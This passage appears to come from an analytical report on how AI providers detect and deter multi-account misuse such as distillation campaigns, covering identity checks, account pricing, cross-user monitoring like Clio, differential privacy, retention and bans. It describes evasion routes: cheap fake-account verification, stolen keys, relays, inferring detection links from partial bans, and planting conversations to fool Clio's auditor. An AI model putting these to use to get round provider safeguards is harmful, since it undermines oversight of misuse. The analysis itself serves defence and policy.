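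SybilRank, from 2012, ranks accounts instead of accepting or rejecting them. It gives trust to a few accounts that staff have verified, and in each round every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The program stops after roughly log(n) rounds for n accounts, or about 20 rounds for a million accounts. By then the trust has spread among the honest accounts, but little has reached the fake ones. The program then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and staff inspect the accounts with the lowest results.

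Chatbot users have no friends on the service, so an AI provider usually has no such graph. The provider knows which accounts belong to the same workspace or company, but an operator can put a hundred fake accounts in one workspace without persuading any real user to connect with them. An honest student who uses a chatbot alone would have no links, and so would look more suspicious than the fake accounts.

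### The price of a phone number

A common barrier is a code sent by text message. OpenAI doesn't generally ask for a phone number before someone uses ChatGPT, but developers need one to create their first API key, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. The company refuses landlines and internet-based numbers because they are associated with fraud.

Vendors sell access to phone numbers for this purpose. They receive the code and pass it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column gives the cost of 20,000 accounts,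 about as many as in the large relay that Anthropic found.

| Country or platform | Average price of one verification | 20,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64,800 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | $20,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5,200 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 | $2,400 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1,600 |

The index's own website, Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, gives a typical price of about 50 cents, which would make the total $10,000. These figures aren't specific to AI providers, whose accounts may cost more or less.

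Some purchases also fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid the average US price for every attempt, including failures, 20,000 working accounts would cost about $24,800 at the lower success rate and $5,800 at the higher one. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

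Whether they really are trivial depends on how much an operator gets out of each account before losing it:

cost per answer = price of an account / answers received before the ban

Faster detection and more expensive accounts each add little to the cost of misuse alone, but they add much more together. In the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a price of 26 cents per account would add 0.04 cents to the cost of an exchange. In the extraction campaign OpenAI found, users averaged four matching prompts over two days. If OpenAI had banned them all at that point, 26-cent accounts would have added 6.5 cents per prompt. With accounts that cost $20, the two figures would be 3 cents and $5.

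The country figures show that regulation can raise the price. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. But a service that accepts numbers from every country is protected only by the price in the cheapest one. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling those with numbers from other countries.

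### Payments, limits and deposits

Some providers give new accounts less access until they have a record of payment. Google's Gemini API has four usage tiers, and the last three require a billing account.

| Tier | Requirement | Spending limit per 10 minutes | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | An active project or free trial | None stated | None stated |
| 1 | A linked billing account | $10 | $250 |
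| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $200 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $200 | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

These limits slow an operator who depends on a few accounts. Someone with 20,000 separate billing accounts in Tier 1 could still spend $5 million before reaching all the caps. Moving them all to Tier 2 would require $2 million in payments, but that money buys services the operator may have wanted anyway. A relay can pass the cost on to its customers, and a thief can use someone else's card. The waiting period may be a bigger obstacle, because an operator who loses accounts quickly has to keep replacements ready.

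A provider could instead require a deposit, which the customer would lose after a ban and otherwise get back. At $50 per account, an operator who lost 20,000 accounts would lose $1 million, while an honest customer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful ban would lose 5 cents on average. But the one customer in a thousand who was wrongly banned would lose the full $50, and people who can't spare $50 couldn't sign up at all. The provider would also profit from wrongful bans unless someone independent heard appeals. Google's closest equivalent is a requirement to buy credits in advance for some Gemini projects, but customers can spend those credits on the service.

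### Identity documents and company records

OpenAI may ask for proof of identity before it gives a customer access to certain products or models. Applicants need a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. When OpenAI introduced the check in 2025, one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, so one person could have verified about four a year. Under the current rule, someone who wanted 20,000 verified accounts would need documents from 20,000 people.

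OpenAI may instead or as well require companies to supply their legal name, address and registration or tax number, which it can compare with official records. Customers who fail either check keep their existing access, so the checks protect only selected models and features. An operator can still hold many unverified accounts for everything else.

Anthropic introduced similar checks in 2026. It asks for them in "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities and routine platform checks, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The company Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to review an appeal. After the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February, Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators had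 most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

Google checks the identity of some customers through their billing accounts. While a check is pending, the customer can't use prepaid Gemini credits, according to a reply to the user Prepmind_AI in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*.

### Trusted access for risky work

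A provider can also keep ordinary accounts easy to get and require much more from people who want a particular dangerous capability. All three companies do this for cybersecurity, where the same request may come from a defender or an intruder. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the company's first version as an "identity and trust-based framework."

| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions |
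|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Individuals for the Blue tier, organisations for Blue or Red | Review of each applicant; for individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Individuals for the lowest of three tiers, organisations for all | Identity or business checks, a description of the work and, for higher tiers, evidence of past security work |
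| Google's Fairwind Program | Organisations | Background checks, strong login security and records of which employees use the model |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows how much evidence a provider can ask for when few people need access. To get the middle tier, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and show a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. Anthropic limits this tier to 75 users per organisation. The highest tier, for teams that test systems such as power grids, is limited to 25, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

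An operator might invent one firm that passes such a review, but inventing hundreds with independently checkable histories would be far harder. The review also delays honest applicants. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, where high demand has slowed reviews.

The programmes also try to stop approved customers from passing on their access. OpenAI prohibits reselling or proxying Daybreak, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* forbids partners from sharing or selling access. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers its clients, and doesn't yet allow products that let those clients prompt the model.

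Trusted access suits capabilities that few honest people need. It offers little protection against distillation, which can use ordinary coding and maths questions that millions of customers also ask.

### Proving one person without a name

All these checks give a provider or its contractor information about who the customer is. An anonymous credential separates that knowledge from use of the service. An issuer confirms that someone is a real person who hasn't already received an allowance, and the provider later sees only that a request comes from someone with allowance left. The simplest version uses one-time tokens:

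1. The issuer checks a person, for example with a passport, and records that this person has received this month's allowance.
2. The person's device creates random numbers to serve as tokens and disguises each one with another random number.
3. The issuer signs a fixed number of disguised tokens without seeing what they contain.
4. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on each original token.
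5. With each request, the device sends one token and its signature. The provider checks the signature and looks for the token in a list of used ones.
6. If the token is new, the provider answers and adds it to the list. If it is already there, the provider rejects the request.

The third and fourth steps rely on a blind signature, which David Chaum invented in the 1980s. In the version based on RSA, a widely used encryption method, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a number to the power d and then to the power e returns the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after division by N. For a token t and a disguise r:

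- the device sends t × rᵉ
- the issuer returns (t × rᵉ)ᵈ = tᵈ × r
- the device divides by r and keeps tᵈ, the signature on t.

For example, let N be 33, e be 3 and d be 7, and let the device choose the token 5 and the disguise 2. The device calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28, which the device divides by 2 to get 14. Anyone can check this signature, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the token, when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7, which a device with token 10 and disguise 16 would also have sent, so it can't recognise the token later, even if it compares records with the provider. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and put the token through a scrambling function first.

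The mathematics hides only the link between the token and its owner. If the issuer gave tokens to only one person that morning, and the provider received one a minute later from the same network address, the issuer and provider could still guess who sent it.

Privacy Pass is a protocol of this kind. Its developers first used it to spare people repeated CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, by giving them several tokens for each puzzle they solved. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a technical standard in 2024. A token proves only that someone passed the issuer's check. If the check was a CAPTCHA, an operator can get more tokens by solving another.

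A rate-limited credential replaces the set of tokens with one credential that contains a secret number. For the i-th request of the day, the device calculates a tag from the secret, the date and i, and sends it with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the tag comes from a valid credential and that i is no higher than the limit, without revealing the secret or i. If the limit is 100, a 101st request that day would have to reuse a value of i, so it would produce a tag that the provider had already seen. Engineers submitted designs of this type to the same standards body in 2025.

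Such a limit could seriously hamper large-scale distillation. At 100 requests per person per day, the Alibaba campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges would have required almost 30,000 people's credentials. But a task split into four parts would stay far below any usable limit. Anonymous tokens could make the task harder to detect, because the provider could no longer tell which requests came from the same person.

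### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different design that keeps that history. Its credentials prove only that the holder is a person. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. The pseudonym stays the same within a service, so a forum or AI provider can allow one account per credential and stop a banned user from returning. Issuers and services can't connect the pseudonyms, even if they cooperate.

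This would let an AI provider link each person's requests without attaching a name to them. The calculations by Sun and colleagues are also more favourable when honest users return under stable identities. An operator could still divide a task among people willing to cooperate.

The proposal allows for several issuers, so that nobody depends on one government or company. This weakens the limit, because a person may get a credential from each. If a provider accepted credentials from five issuers, as few as 4,000 people could hold 20,000 accounts.

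Adler and colleagues call for pilots but don't recommend a particular design. They cite a Person Credential in British Columbia as a relevant implementation, and suggest building new ones on existing documents such as digital driving licences. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 identity checks accept only physical documents and explicitly refuse digital licences.

### Stolen keys, rented identities and relays

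The most direct objection to identity checks is that they verify the person who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. In its September collection of cases, Anthropic describes attackers who stole an AI API key during intrusions and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those attacks would have gone through even if the key's owner had passed every identity check.

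Providers can reduce this problem by making stolen access expire sooner. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme who still use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the programme's lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have cut three weeks of use to one at most, unless the thief could also steal the new key. OpenAI says it requires individual Daybreak users to hold a physical key whose login secret nobody can copy. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reports that Google is moving Gemini developers to keys tied to a specific identity within its cloud service, and blocking leaked keys faster.

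An operator can also pay people to verify accounts in their own names. The Cambridge index tracks the price of text messages but not of rented identities. If renting an identity cost $20, 20,000 accounts would cost $400,000, compared with $5,200 using US phone verifications. A state or large company could afford the higher price, but many fraudsters couldn't. If each person could have only one account, sellers would also risk losing their own access in a ban, though that matters little to people who don't want to use the service.

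Relays are harder to stop this way because a reseller can be a real company with real documents. MiniMax ran its relay through a shell company, and a business register can confirm that a company exists but doesn't show whose requests it forwards. Verifying a business lets the provider hold it to a contract that forbids resale, but the provider still has to detect the resale.

Checks can also fail by themselves. OpenAI found a fault in its verification of individual Daybreak users, removed the affected accounts' access and asked people to apply again.

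### People who can't pass the checks

Each barrier excludes some honest people along with the operators. In *Request for Manual Review*, a post on Google's developer forum, Kass_Turing describes a restricted project for small personal tests and asks to keep using the free tier without setting up billing. A Google representative recommended age and phone verification and, if those didn't help, prepaid credit or a billing account. Another user in the thread had already verified a phone number and turned on two-step login, and was eventually given the same advice. Someone without a bank card may be unable to buy credit or set up billing, and so remain restricted.

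Identity checks can also leave people with no way to get access. OpenAI's staff can't override a failed result, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. On OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge describes submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical document, after which the organisation could not try again. Other developers refuse to be checked. One contributor to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, another thread on the forum, was tired of handing over ID and later learning that it had leaked. These examples can't be used to estimate how many people are shut out, because those who pass without trouble rarely post about it.

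A provider can limit the damage by offering several ways to qualify and by asking for more only when someone wants a riskier capability or a higher volume. But operators will choose the cheapest way. If a provider accepts a passport, a bank card or a 10-cent phone verification for the same access, an operator can qualify each account for 10 cents.

### The power of the issuer

If many services required a personhood credential, its issuer could exclude a person from much of the internet by refusing or cancelling it. Adler and colleagues list checks on the power of issuers and service providers among the main conditions for using the credentials safely, along with equal access, free expression and resistance to attack. They argue that doing nothing is also risky, because institutions overwhelmed by fake users may adopt identity systems that tie a person's legal name to a full record of their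 online activity.

Having several competing issuers would reduce this power, but would also allow the extra accounts already described. It wouldn't stop an issuer from being dishonest. A government that runs covert campaigns could issue 20,000 credentials to people who don't exist, and the privacy protections would prevent a provider from tracing the resulting accounts back to particular credentials. A provider could stop accepting that government's credentials, but honest citizens with no other credential would then lose access.

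## What does monitoring across users cost in privacy, and can the cost be reduced?

As long as extra accounts are cheap, a provider has to compare accounts to find misuse campaigns, and nearly all the accounts it compares belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Limiting who can read the records, and for how long, reduces those people's loss of privacy. But a provider can't ban an account without knowing which one it is, so enforcement always needs some identifiable data.

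### What comparison adds to ordinary screening

A per-session monitor can read a conversation, act on it and keep nothing, but a cross-account monitor requires the provider to store earlier conversations or something calculated from them. In one of Khilar's estimates, a campaign that differs only slightly from ordinary traffic takes about nine weeks to detect, but AI companies often keep business customers' prompts for only 30 days.

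The monitor also compares conversations from unrelated users. Someone who asks about a rare illness may be grouped with 50 other patients, and an analyst who suspects a spam network may then read all their messages.

Links between accounts can reveal as much as the messages do. A person might use one account for work and another, under an invented name, to ask about leaving a violent partner. If the person uses both accounts on the same phone, the provider can link them, and so can anyone who steals the provider's records or obtains them through a court.

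People can also come under suspicion because of what others do. Liao and colleagues, whose monitor searches past requests for parts of the same task, warn that it may combine unrelated requests into what looks like a harmful plan and block a harmless user. They say deploying it would raise problems of consent, storage, access and auditing, and they offer it only as a way to choose cases for further checks.

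### Arguments for and against

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises how people use Anthropic's Claude, and makes the providers' case for monitoring across users. It argues that a company can't anticipate every misuse before it releases a model, and that some abuse is visible only across many conversations. It favours summaries over human review because staff couldn't read the millions of messages people send each day, and because summaries expose less. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may still find the system invasive, and they respond by publishing how it works.

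Government access to data was also a concern that came up when the researchers consulted experts on privacy and civil liberties. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company processes data requests from governments and police, and these requests may cover the content of conversations. A provider that stores a conversation to catch spammers may therefore have to hand it over for an unrelated reason.

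Privacy researchers have criticised the safeguards. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, argue that combining several layers of informal protection doesn't make the protection strong, and that users need a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system with such a guarantee, but note that it covers only the published summaries. It doesn't address the risk of collecting everyone's conversations in one place.

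Much of this disagreement is about how far users should have to trust the provider. Access rules protect users only while the provider follows them, and a new owner can drop the rules or a careless employee can break them. Data that the provider never stored stays safe even if the provider's policy changes.

### How Clio works

Clio turns a large sample of conversations into short descriptions of what groups of people do:

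1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts one of these answers into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves every centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
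4. The program discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary.
6. Another model, the auditor, rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the program removes those that reveal too much.
7. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price, 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900.

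Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 generated conversations in 15 languages, whose topics were known in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84% right. When staff checked real groups by hand, an average of 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. Banning everyone in a group of 1,000 could therefore include about 30 people who were grouped by mistake, even if the group's description was correct. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based only on these groups.

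In the privacy test of 5,000 real conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals and 1.5% of the individual summaries. It gave almost all the group summaries a 5 and the rest a 4. The auditor had scored 98% on 1,237 test examples, but staff and models had made the private examples by inserting invented details into harmless summaries. A model also handled the earlier step of removing private details, and the researchers acknowledge that failures at different stages may be correlated.

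### Finding coordinated abuse

Clio found a large group in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts that resold access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their text enough to defeat a search for identical strings.

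For safety investigations like these, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum group size and the auditor, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises automatic anonymisation when it uses Clio for research or to study overall use. The privacy test supports that promise, but it is not evidence about privacy in safety investigations, where users depend on access controls instead.

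The three cases are successes, so they don't show how often a suspicious group turned out to be innocent. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

### Opening the system to outsiders

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In a pilot described by Anthropic (2026), research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and received only descriptions of groups of conversations, along with counts. When such a study turns up misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its enforcement team.

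Anthropic also asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the team did not identify anyone in two weeks, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in response.

A minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are real. Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack that fills a group with planted conversations that resemble one person's and are written to make the models reveal that person's details. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations and 100 invented medical ones, and assumed that the attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models, the best attack named the right disease for 39% of patients,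 compared with 22% for an informed guess. A cautious version of the attack named a disease for only 17% of patients but was always right.

Across four families of models, the auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had learned a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. It treated age, gender and illness as too general to identify anyone, although together they were enough.

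Anthropic acknowledges the risk but considers the attack impractical, because an outsider doesn't know when a study will take place and most planted conversations would miss the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious operators already send Claude millions of messages. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, or 1 in 400. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would have to send about 20,000, which a large relay could easily do. But the victim's own conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being selected. Sampling therefore protects any particular person fairly well, but the minimum group size adds little protection against someone with thousands of accounts.

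### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one account can change a published result. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are the same except that one contains an extra account, and let M be the program that produces the result. The program is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, adding or removing one account can make any result at most about 1.105 times as likely.

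Suppose a provider wants to publish how many accounts belong to each of 10,000 groups, and each account is counted at most once. The provider can meet the definition by adding random noise to every count, drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. A group of 500 accounts might appear as 489 or 512, which is still informative. A group of 5 would be hard to tell from an empty one, because either might appear as 21 or −8.

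If the provider publishes only counts above 50, the group of 500 will practically always appear and the group of 5 will appear about once in 180 tries. About 34 of 10,000 empty groups will also appear by chance. If each account could belong to ten groups, the noise would have to be ten times as large.

Written summaries are harder to protect than counts. Urania sorts conversations into groups, adding noise when it places the centres of the groups and when it counts their members, and skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A language model then picks keywords from a fixed list for sampled conversations, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The final summary uses only the most frequent keywords, so the model that writes it is never given the conversations.

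The privacy guarantee makes Urania's results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those of a simplified Clio. When they reduced the combined ε for grouping and keywords from 15 to 3, the share of topics that Urania covered fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even an ε of 3 allows one conversation to make a result 20 times as likely. Urania also protects single conversations rather than whole accounts, so it gives very little protection to people with many conversations. With an ε of 0.1 per conversation, 100 conversations from one person could together make a result up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely.

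### Small groups and small campaigns

The noise that hides a patient among 5 accounts also hides a campaign of 5 accounts. When δ is 0, applying the definition k times shows that any alarm based on the published results must satisfy

chance of detecting k accounts ≤ e^(kε) × false alarm rate

The table shows how often a noisy count would reveal a campaign if ε is 0.1, the provider accepts a 1% false alarm rate, and the group would otherwise be empty.

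| Accounts in the campaign | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 83% |
| 500 | Almost 100% |

For 5 and 20 accounts, these figures equal the limit, so no cleverer analysis of the published results could do better.

A ban is even harder to reconcile with the definition of differential privacy, because the program has to name an account. It can't name an account that isn't in the data, so under the definition, the probability of naming an account that is in the data can be at most δ. If δ is 1 in 100,000, the program would almost never name a guilty account.

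A provider can still use noisy counts to decide when to look more closely. Analysts could watch the counts and ask for access to identifiable records only after an alarm. Fewer people would then see private conversations, but the provider would need another way to detect campaigns that use only a few accounts.

### Monitoring without reading

A provider that monitors only metadata, such as times, network addresses and payment cards, doesn't have to keep prompts. Several methods already described work this way, including BotGraph's search for shared networks and Khilar's timing tests.

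These methods can show that accounts belong together, but they rarely show what the accounts are used for. In the earlier example with ten honest pools of accounts for every campaign, 10 of every 11 alarms are about honest customers, and the provider would struggle to tell which ones without reading any text. Metadata can also reveal private information. An account that becomes active at three every morning on a hospital's network reveals something about its owner, and a phone shared between accounts can reveal who is behind a pseudonym. Anonymous credentials can hide a customer's name, but the prompts may still reveal it.

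Embeddings don't solve the privacy problem, because a program trained for the purpose can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding.

Another approach is to run the monitor on secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read. The processor also signs a statement of which program is running, so a customer can check that it is the agreed one. The monitor could compare conversations there and release only an alarm.

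OpenAI is testing a system with a similar aim, called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system is meant to identify misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. If such a system compares requests only within one customer's business, it will miss a campaign spread across several customers.

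Any monitor that connects today's request with last week's has to store some information about last week's. Some processors can hide that information from the provider's staff, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from them by measuring their timing or power use. Customers also need to know what the monitoring program looks for, since the same hardware could run one that flags political dissent. Publishing the program would show them, but it would also help people running misuse campaigns test those campaigns against it.

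False alarms also become harder to correct. In the earlier example, analysts would have no text to help them dismiss the roughly 5,000 false alarms a day. The provider would have to ask customers for their records or act on evidence it couldn't check.

### What providers keep, and for how long

Flagged conversations stay in storage far longer than others. The table shows Anthropic's retention rules for consumer and business accounts, its default for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 generation of models, and OpenAI's usual rule for developers.

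| Data | Storage period |
|---|---|
| Business chats that a user deletes from Claude | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Prompts and answers from Anthropic's newest models | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for those conversations | Up to 7 years |
| OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse by developers | Up to 30 days |

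The two-year rule keeps the conversations that a per-session monitor has flagged as suspicious. In a distributed campaign, most conversations look harmless, so they are deleted first. If the monitor flags 20% of a campaign's sessions, an investigator who starts after the other records have expired will see only those sessions.

The rule also applies to false alarms. A service with 5,000 false alarms a day would hold about 3.6 million innocent conversations after two years. Some would be especially personal. Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, possibly because CVs contain so many personal details.

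Some businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after processing. Hospitals and law firms may need such terms to meet their own obligations. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't compare new requests with old ones. Clio's safety investigations, for instance, exclude trusted organisations with these contracts. Someone who stole such an organisation's key, or a relay that passed the approval process, would escape the same scrutiny.

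Anthropic tried to close the gap in June 2026 by requiring 30-day data storage for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Businesses with zero-retention contracts had to turn storage on to use them, and customers of Amazon's cloud had to agree to share data with Anthropic, according to AWS. In August OpenAI said it expected to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed the policy less than three months after the launch, following objections from businesses.

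Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases. The programme uses automated monitoring and gives customers the option to keep the stored data in cloud systems they control. Until it is ready, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Customer-controlled storage suits a hospital that wants to keep control of patient data, but it could make investigations harder, because the records would be stored in many places and a customer under suspicion might control the evidence.

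### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any data that a provider can connect to a person, including data under a pseudonym. A provider may process such data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's rights don't outweigh that interest. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so a provider has a good argument for looking for fake accounts.

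It is harder to show that the monitoring is necessary. If payment and timing records would reveal the same campaigns, a provider will struggle to justify comparing everyone's messages. If OpenAI's system works without storing prompts, its competitors will also find it harder to argue that they must store them. People tell chatbots about their health, religion, sexuality and political opinions. This information has extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify processing it.

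The law also limits what a provider can do with data it already has. The provider must collect data for a specific purpose, may not reuse it for an incompatible one, and must delete it once the original purpose no longer requires it. A provider that stored prompts to detect abuse could not simply use them for advertising.

People also have a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a computer if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for example when a contract requires the decision, but even then the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Losing a chatbot account may not be serious enough for a casual user, but a developer whose product stops working has a stronger claim. European regulators expect the reviewer to have real influence over the outcome, so a person who approves thousands of bans without reviewing the cases would not satisfy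 the rule.

Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. Anthropic assesses the results it releases to researchers against draft European guidelines, which set three criteria for anonymity: nobody can single out a person in the data, match the data to other information about that person, or draw a specific conclusion about them. The safety investigations can't meet these criteria because their purpose is to identify accounts.

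### Wrongful bans and appeals

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals (equal to about 3.6% of bans) and reversed 1,700 bans (equal to about 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans).

None of these percentages is an error rate, because wrongly banned people may not know they can appeal or may switch to another service, and reviewers may reject justified appeals. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, the total number of wrongful bans would be about 47,000. The actual number could be far lower, because operators with thousands of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, or higher, if reviewers often side with the original decision. Some reversals may concern bans from before July, and some December appeals may still have been pending at the end of the period.

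The figures also combine bans for different reasons, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they don't show how many accounts Anthropic banned because of a link to another account. No one can calculate a false positive rate from them either, because that requires knowing how many innocent accounts Anthropic monitored.

A provider could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. If they found 10 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the error rate would probably lie between about 0.5% and 1.8%. For 1.45 million bans, that would mean roughly 7,000 to 27,000 wrongly banned accounts.

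Bans based on links between accounts are also harder to contest. A user can explain a suspicious conversation, but not why a stranger's account used the same address or sent similar requests. Showing the user the stranger's messages would violate the stranger's privacy, but the provider could at least say what kind of link it found, such as a shared payment card, and let a reviewer with access to both accounts check the user's explanation.

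## What happens after a campaign is found, and can providers pool what they know?

A ban rarely ends a campaign, because the operator can open new accounts. According to 新智元, OpenAI aims only to limit how much material distillers get and to make it slower and more expensive to obtain. Providers can do this in several ways, but most of them reveal to the operator some of what the provider has noticed.

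| Response | What it limits | What the operator can learn | Cost to an honest customer treated this way by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban one account | That account's requests | Which account the provider noticed | Loss of access |
| Ban all linked accounts together | Most of the campaign, until the operator replaces them | Which accounts the provider could link | Loss of access, perhaps because of a stranger's conduct |
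| Ask for more identity or payment checks | Accounts whose holders can't pass | That the account is under suspicion | Delay, or loss of access |
| Slow the traffic | The number of answers per day | Perhaps nothing, if the service just seems busy | Slower work |
| Reveal less in each answer | The value of the answers for training | That some information is no longer available | Less useful answers |
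| Keep watching | Nothing yet | Nothing | More scrutiny of private messages |

If a provider bans accounts one group at a time, the operator can compare the banned accounts with the surviving ones to work out how they were linked. For example, if 100 accounts use two payment cards and only the 50 on one card are banned, that card is the likely reason. Banning every linked account at once leaves fewer survivors to compare, but it also makes a wrong link more harmful, since one mistake can shut out a whole office.

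### Acting now or watching longer

Suppose a campaign has 1,000 accounts that each collect 100 answers a day, and the provider has found 200 of them. If the provider bans those now, the operator changes tactics and the provider finds no more. If it watches for five more days, it finds 900 in total and bans them together.

| | Ban 200 now | Ban 900 after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected in the first five days | 400,000 | 500,000 |
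| Answers collected per day after that | 80,000 | 10,000 |

If the provider waits, the operator collects 100,000 more answers before the ban but 70,000 fewer each day after it, so waiting reduces the total within a day and a half of the ban. But this assumes the operator can't replace the accounts in that time, and in the February distillation cases replacements appeared within hours. Against such an operator, waiting helps only if the provider learns something that will also expose the replacements, such as which proxies the account supplier uses.

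Anthropic benefited from detecting MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, because it could follow the campaign from data collection to product launch. Anthropic does not say whether it delayed any bans to do this. In OpenAI's case from July, the number of suspicious users rose from 4,000 to 15,000 in the last few days before the shutdown. OpenAI may have spent the preceding weeks watching, or it may have understood the early traces only in hindsight, but by the end each extra day allowed many more suspicious users.

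Waiting is easier to justify for distillation, where each answer adds a little, than for a request about making a virus more dangerous, where one answer may be enough. A provider can also refuse the dangerous request immediately but leave the accounts open while it investigates. The operator learns only a little from the refusal, because honest users get refusals too.

### Responses the user can't see

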